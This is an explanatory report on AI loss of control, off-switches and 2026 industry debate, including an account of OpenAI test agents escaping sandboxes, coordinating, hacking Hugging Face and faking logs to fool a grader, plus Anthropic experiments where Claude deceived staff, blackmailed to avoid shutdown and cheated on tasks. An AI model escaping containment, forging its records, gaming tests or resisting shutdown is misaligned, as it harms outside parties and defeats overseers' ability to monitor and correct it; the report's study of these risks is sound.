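# Technology leaders on human control of AI and the off-switch

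## What do loss of control, human oversight and an off-switch mean?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to watch, correct and stop an AI system, and an off-switch is any mechanism that lets them stop it. Hall recounts in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly backed the call. Within days Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested mandatory shutdown mechanisms. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from conflating slowing the industry with being able to shut down a system.

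The idea of cutting a machine's power is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) considered where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they do. He mentioned the off-switch only in passing, saying that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not discuss whether the switch would work. He said the danger, if it came at all, would come within the next thousand years.

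### The basic terms

A manufacturer might use AI to check each incoming bill against the purchase order and pay the supplier. This is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software, accounts or machines. Its decisions come from a *model*, a program that has learned from large amounts of data. The manufacturer rents the model over the internet from the company that developed it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, so the label keeps passing to newer ones.

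A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. A developer can keep them on its own servers or publish them as *open weights*. Once they are published, anyone can run and copy the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Companies disagree about this practice. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter on open weights in summer 2026, although it stated that it had never advocated a ban.

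*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two ways it can arise, neither of which requires malice or any inner experience in the machine. First, people may set a goal that doesn't fully capture what they want. For example, training that rewards an invoice agent for the number of bills it clears may teach it to approve doubtful ones. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

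*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it more narrowly as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard the company was "not there yet", although its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it merged. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The difference is partly because Amodei applies the term to AI's growing role in building the next generation of models, even before that process is fully autonomous. Both texts warn that development could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

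### How much has to go wrong

If the invoice agent pays a bill twice and a clerk halts it, the agent has malfunctioned. But if the agent responds to the clerk revoking its login by finding another employee's password and continuing to pay bills, the manufacturer has started to lose control of it on a small scale.

Many experts would reserve "loss of control" for something far worse. Bengio and colleagues confine it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires that a system has capabilities that can undermine human control, that it tends to use them that way, and that people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. They distinguish this from *passive* loss of control, in which people gradually hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in control, even though no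 system evades them. The executives' dispute is mostly about the active kind.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, went through the existing definitions and found no agreed one. Some require an AI more intelligent than humans, others only a sufficiently capable machine. Some imply that the loss is permanent, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. They propose to grade events by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

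- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines loss of control much more broadly. It includes any case outside structured testing in which an advanced system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if nobody has tried and failed to stop it.

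Whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei takes the incident very seriously but grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The incident looks like a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, and it falls well short of the scenarios in the international report. Whether it would count under the bill is arguable, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test but had left the environment built for it. Readers therefore can't learn much from an executive's estimate of the chance of "losing control" until they know which degree the executive means.

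*Misuse* is a separate risk, in which a person directs the harm. For example, a thief misuses the invoice agent by hiding instructions in a bill that make it send money to the wrong account. Amodei lists losing control of AI systems separately from their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and Bengio and colleagues also classify loss of control under malfunctions rather than malicious use. They acknowledge that the categories can overlap, because somebody could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control. The distinction still matters for off-switches, because a developer can close a criminal customer's account without the model resisting, whereas a misaligned system may itself work to stay on.

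Human oversight includes more than an off-switch. The manufacturer might require a clerk to approve each payment before it goes out, which engineers call a human in the loop, or it might let the agent pay and have somebody read the logs afterwards. Both arrangements depend on how carefully people check, and a clerk who approves four hundred payments a day by reflex provides very little oversight. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

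### What an off-switch can stop

There is no single red button. People can stop AI at several levels, and the switches for them sit in different hands.

| What stops | Who can usually stop it | What happens to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The manufacturer | A single payment fails, and the agent moves on to the next bill. |
| One agent | The manufacturer | The invoice agent halts and clerks take over. The manufacturer's other agents keep working. |
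| A customer's account | The software supplier, cloud company or model developer | Every agent that the manufacturer runs through that account halts, including those that order parts or answer customers. |
| A deployed model | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | The agent halts, and so do other customers' agents that depend on the same model, unless they can fall back on another one. |
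| A training run | The developer | Nothing. The agent uses a finished model, and only that model's successor is late. |
| A data centre | The operator | The agent halts if the model runs only there. If other sites also serve the model, work may resume after an interruption. |
| All chips of a type | Whoever controls the chips' authorisation | The agent halts if its model runs on those chips, along with every other program that needs them. |

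The smallest off-switches are already on sale. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers one that can halt a request, a session, one running copy of an agent or, in an emergency, everything under a customer's account. MuleSoft says that on most platforms the only way to stop an agent is to shut down the shared software in which agents run, which takes the healthy ones offline too. Okta, which manages logins for businesses, describes a more manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises its access. The agent then cannot obtain new access tokens, the digital passes that open other systems. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger these steps automatically. At the manufacturer, somebody would first have to notice that the payments looked wrong, and then deal with the tokens the agent already held.

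A developer stops a deployed model by halting inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers. Lieu's bill also lists milder options, including slowing the model down, switching off a single capability, and moving the operations that depend on the model to an earlier version. The invoice agent, for example, might no longer be able to make payments but still be able to read bills. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights even after a shutdown, so the model could be started again.

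Stopping a training run is a different kind of intervention because it affects a system that customers do not yet use. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) specifies that the company paused parts of its frontier-model development.

Shutting down the computers in one building is easy. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, though he called doing the same worldwide almost impossible. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a powerful system also runs across many computers at once, so there may be no single plug to pull. In theory, controls on chips could get round this. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from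 the authorities every minute and stop working if none came. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. For such a licence to cover all cutting-edge chips, the countries with access to them would have to coordinate.

Whether any of these switches would work on a capable system that evades shutdown is a separate question. Open weights remove some of the switches from the outset. If the manufacturer has downloaded an open-weights model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no account to suspend and no server to turn off. The manufacturer's own controls remain, as would any built into the chips.

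### Stopping a system, pacing and pausing

An off-switch acts on a particular system or on the machines it runs on. *Pacing* is a demand that the whole industry deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. A *pause* is a halt to the training of more capable systems. Amodei says pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so; it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI safety commentator Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour.

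Under pacing, the manufacturer gets its next model later, and under a pause it keeps its current one until the pause ends. Neither policy stops the agent from sending tonight's payments, even if it is emptying the company's bank account. A working off-switch would stop the agent, but it would not slow the arrival of more capable models.

A leader can therefore hold one of these positions without the others. A company can sell an off-switch for AI agents without having a view on how fast frontier AI should advance. Someone who doubts that people could switch off a much more capable system has reason to want a pause before anyone builds it. Amodei thinks pausing or slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argues for pacing development now that researchers can learn more from them.

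News reports often blur these differences. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models, in a passage Scientific American quotes in full. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) described the same text as urging an industrywide pause. Wanting the option to pause is a weaker position than wanting a pause. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is also about the option. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, mentions an "option to buy time" and the competitive pressure on each company and country.

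That pressure also makes a pause by one company different from a pause by all of them. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This commitment covers only OpenAI's own training, so every competitor would be free to continue.

### Who the industry leaders are

In this report, "industry leader" means a head or founder of a company that builds, sells or supplies advanced AI, or a prominent investor in such companies. The term excludes researchers and other employees, including most of those who signed the July letter. Leaders in different businesses could switch off different things.

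Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the frontier models. They can halt a training run or withdraw a model, but they risk falling behind competitors if they slow down alone. Cloud and software companies, among them Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, rent out computing or sell products built on models. They control customer accounts, and the cloud companies also control data centres. These companies can sell an off-switch as a product as well as use it as a precaution. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia under Jensen Huang, supply the hardware. They could build authorisation into it, but a long pause in training would threaten demand for their chips. Some companies belong in more than one group, because Google, for example, develops models, runs a cloud business and designs its own chips. Investors such as Marc Andreessen cannot shut down AI systems themselves, but they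 have money in companies that can.

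## What happened in 2026 to bring the question to the fore?

Over the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work of building new models. They also disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and colleagues who were staying agreed with much of what he wrote.

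### AI's growing share of AI research

In *When AI builds itself*, the June publication that put Claude's share of new code above 80%, Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

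Anthropic's experiments bear more directly on recursive self-improvement. The company asks each new model to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People still set the goal in that test, and choosing goals is harder to automate. Anthropic also selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong path and asked its models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

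Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. It considers this one of several possibilities. Another is that capable models might find better ways to align the next generation.

OpenAI's counterpart came three months later, after the incident described below. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that internal results pointed to progress continuing into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026). The essay gives no figures for AI's share of OpenAI's research, so outsiders have less to check than in Anthropic's case. Pachocki does not think that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice, but OpenAI directs its research towards automating AI research because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki also warned that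 OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out, was becoming less reliable.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 7 July OpenAI resumed a large round of cybersecurity tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to break in and bring back a short string of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an unreleased research model trained for persistence was behind most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

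Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on tasks like these began looking for ways to cheat. The fullest account of what they did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had turned an internal software store into a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining software flaws with login credentials that users had left exposed online.

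The attack was a by-product of trying to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected an automated grader to read their logs and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test, and METR believes the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had calculated.

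OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's account is more convincing because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and because many of those agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

The agents also divided the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others useful information. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

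Agents reached the internet on 8 July and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, though it suspects that some outside process killed them. The stop was very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

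Hugging Face was also the first to tell the public about the break-in, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alarm went off about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Staff investigated and found on 20 July that OpenAI's own models had probably broken into Hugging Face. They stopped the tests, and the company disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model on 25 July, but didn't find and shut down one more version from the same family until 29 July.

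The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, copied four private code repositories, and taken credentials and some private data. They had also used a customer's account at a second company to store files and broken into a customer's application hosted by a third. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. The blogger Dubach points out that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, but adds that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

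### A warning, or one company's lapse?

There is a good case for treating the incident as OpenAI's failure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and late that month an internal team saw one using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it and let the tests resume, while its incident response leaders still did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI had an off-switch and could have stopped these agents at any point in those weeks, but the people able to use it saw no reason to.

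OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Pachocki adds that the agents kept to one limit and did not try to manipulate people. On this reading, the harm was slight and the remedy is mostly better security and faster responses, including new shutdown procedures at OpenAI.

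Poor security let the agents get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI traced this partly to training, which sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings for a shortcut. The probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Other developers also train models by rewarding results, so the same thing could happen with their models.

The faked logs are more worrying than the stolen files. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had faked some of the recorded actions. The cases it found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. But people use such logs to oversee agents, and they might not notice a more skilful forgery.

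The investigation could not establish how much further such agents would go, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave that question out and nearly all the transcripts came from a single week. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR reports losing nothing important to its conclusions. METR had so much material that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

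Similar incidents at other companies suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and that both companies paused some evaluations. Anthropic's cases were milder. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during controlled tests, but there are no reports of hundreds of them attacking a company together. The Decoder adds that METR had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

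By the end of July, employees of several companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The Axios piece *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described this as a sign that Anthropic's fear of AI outrunning human control was spreading to its competitors' staff.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X late on Tuesday, 8 September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Huamani also says Tuesday, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says Monday. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

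Coxon alleged that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and that neither was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept going because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He objected that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call the safety work fake.

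Coxon's posts do not fit well with the frequent charge from the industry's critics that such warnings are advertising, though both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, although he still held a stake in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he had worked there for only four months. His posts are therefore better evidence of what people inside the companies fear than of any particular misconduct.

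Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but was worried about what recursive self-improvement might produce.

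OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, but two days before Coxon's posts, Pachocki had conceded part of the charge, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists on 8 September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, two days after it published its report on the Hugging Face incident.

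An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record, telling City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. The spokesperson added that the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together. This comes close to accepting Coxon's point about competition, because it implies that one company's restraint is not enough. Amodei made that argument at length four days after the resignation, in his essay calling for pacing.

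## How likely do industry leaders think it is that AI will escape human control?

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast assumes a swarm about as misaligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. Amodei does not say how likely this is. Veiga (2026) reported the forecast for the Associated Press in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, including the condition that the danger arises unless companies spend more time on safeguards.

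Few leaders estimate the chance of AI escaping human control specifically. When they give a number, it is usually their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine this probability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10 to 20% and says anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Leaders' reasons are therefore more informative than their numbers.

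In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined hundreds of other researchers and executives in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. The statement did not mention how likely extinction was, or whether it would come from misuse or loss of control, which probably made it easier to sign.

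### Amodei: training produces behaviour nobody planned

Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI changed little between 2023 and 2025. On a podcast in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%, combining the risk from the models themselves with the risk from people misusing them. In 2025 he spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neither figure is an estimate of loss of control alone.

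Amodei set out his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner and at least ten times as fast as a person. He lists five dangers from such a country. The first is loss of control, which he calls "autonomy risks". The others are misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption and the indirect effects of very rapid change. He thinks the country would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it tried, so the risk depends on how likely it is to try.

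Some people say AI would never escape human control because developers train models to do what people ask. They point out that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning on its owner. Amodei replies that training a model is closer to growing something than to building it, and that models have already shown obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating that their developers did not want.

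At the other extreme, some theorists think AI takeover is almost inevitable. They argue that power is useful for almost any goal, so a model trained on many tasks should learn to seek power in general, including over people. Amodei considers this argument vague and thinks people mistake it for a proof. He objects that it assumes a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from their training text.

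His own position requires fewer assumptions. He argues that some of the strange behaviours that come out of training will be coherent and persistent, that some of those will be destructive, and that the destruction models could cause grows as they become more capable. He does not need to predict which destructive behaviour will emerge. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that people deserve to die for eating animals.

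The essay supports this with three experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics object that such tests trap a model into behaving badly. The third experiment is less open to this objection because it used Anthropic's real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

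That last result supports both sides to some extent. Changing the wording fixed a serious fault, which suggests that developers can deal with such faults once they know about them. But few people would have predicted that a ban on cheating could make a model worse. Amodei worries that training contains many more problems of this kind, and that developers may find some of them too late. Testing before release is only partly reassuring, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse.

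Amodei also faces criticism from people more pessimistic about AI. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that pessimists have argued carefully for the conclusion that AI would pursue a goal single-mindedly, rather than treating it as a hidden assumption. The same discussion includes the point that a system with complicated motives could still behave as ruthlessly as one with a simple goal. Amodei's evidence about varied characters can't rule this out because it comes from models less capable than the ones he fears.

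His tone darkened over the year, though he gave no new number. In January he called the odds good if people acted carefully. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thought the risks had clearly arrived, and in September he called for pacing. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. On this view, his earlier 25% was partly a forecast of how companies and governments would behave.

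### Altman: even aligned AI might be beyond control

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As OpenAI grew, he talked more about the benefits. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from before the events of 2026, describes him as a worried leader who had begun to play down the risk of extinction in public.

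The older worry returned in the autumn of 2026. Altman told Axios in September that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". A few days later, Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman considers no gamble with humanity acceptable. In October he argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*.

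These statements are compatible if the harm Altman would accept falls far short of catastrophe. But the first is still hard to take literally, because he has acknowledged that the chance of catastrophe is above zero, and if no gamble were acceptable, any chance above zero would rule out building superintelligence. Presumably he means that nobody should knowingly take a large risk, but he hasn't said what counts as large.

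Altman has been clearer about what he fears. On a podcast reported in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* on 5 November, he described two ways AI could go badly wrong. In one, people cede control of the future to far more capable systems, "intentionally or accidentally", and cannot get it back. In the other, a single person, company or country becomes much too powerful. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that two weeks later he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea". According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея* (2026), he said people in Silicon Valley increasingly discuss letting AI gradually take over decisions in large institutions. At the same event, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, echoed Pachocki's worry about monitoring, because more capable models can do difficult work while writing out less of their reasoning.

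On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even if developers align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, remarks drily that the head of one of the biggest AI companies is well placed to act on that concern.

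Amodei mostly fears a system that pursues the wrong goal. Altman's argument would hold even for a system that pursues the right one, because people who cannot follow what it is doing cannot tell whether they should correct it. They might keep every formal power to stop it but not know when to use that power. This is close to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, and better training alone would not prevent it. A perfectly aligned system might explain itself and defer to people, but they would have to trust it to do so, with no independent way to check.

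### Musk: the same odds, with a shrug

Musk's estimate has stayed at 10 to 20%, though the most recent source for it is second-hand. In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him those odds of AI destroying humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). In July, The Economist had asked Musk whether he still put the same odds on killer robots bringing down civilisation. Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026) reports that he did not deny the danger but advised people to enjoy the ride and leave the stop button alone.

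Musk now sounds more fatalistic. Asked about the threat from AI at the All-In Summit in September, he joked that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026). On 2 December the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Маск* (2026) that he thinks there is always some chance of humanity coming close to extinction, whether through a natural disaster, a world war or AI. That is true, but it treats AI as just another hazard, even though people are building AI and do not build natural disasters.

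Musk gave an unusual reason for optimism in a Fox News interview in April 2023. He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably not wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He said that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but are glad that chimpanzees exist. Chimpanzees, however, have no say in what happens to their forests. People might likewise survive in Musk's good outcome without controlling anything, so his estimate of 10 to 20% may leave out many futures in which AI has escaped human control.

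### Google, Microsoft and the industry's elders

Hassabis declines to give a figure. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible, but that a number would suggest a precision nobody has. His colleague Lila Ibrahim also calls the odds of extinction "not zero" (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). According to the headline, Ibrahim disagrees with Musk. Ibrahim disputes his rosier predictions, such as his claim that money won't matter by 2036, but does not offer rival odds of extinction.

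Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told Fridman in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he was still optimistic, because the higher the risk, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. This is a serious argument, since people do respond to danger, but it requires a warning that they recognise in time. In July 2026 a fairly harmless incident led several executives to call for slower progress, which partly supports Pichai's view. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving for weeks and let the tests go on, which shows how the argument could fail.

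Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the law would act as a brake, because nobody can deploy a powerful AI system unless some person or company is liable for what it does. Liability may well deter a company from selling a dangerous model, but it has less effect on internal testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, dismissed talk of existential risk as a distraction in 2023, but by November 2025 he was writing that nobody had a reassuring answer for how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. For that reason, he wants Microsoft to build superintelligence with strict limits.

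Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2015 that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned about superintelligence. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023), he still took seriously the possibility that a very capable AI might set goals that conflict with humanity's. But he placed that possibility anywhere from a decade to a century away and did not want it to distract from more immediate harms. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which former Google head Eric Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI if systems doing AI research advance faster than people can supervise. Neither Gates nor Schmidt gave odds in those texts.

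### Leaders who think the danger small or misdescribed

Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained on a podcast in January 2026 that well-respected people had done damage by telling end-of-the-world stories that belong in science fiction. He argued that fear discourages the investment that would make AI safer. That could be true of investment in reliability and security, but more investment would not help if capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them, as Anthropic and OpenAI both fear.

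Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called people who spread doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in 2017. His view had shifted somewhat by July 2025, when he announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence for everyone. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published as open weights. He did not say whether those concerns included loss of control.

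Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, goes furthest in dismissing the risk. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that because it has not evolved to fight for survival, it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Lists of p(doom) estimates give his as 0%. His argument works against the idea of a machine that comes alive and hates people, but it doesn't address the Hugging Face attack, which can be explained without supposing that the agents were alive.

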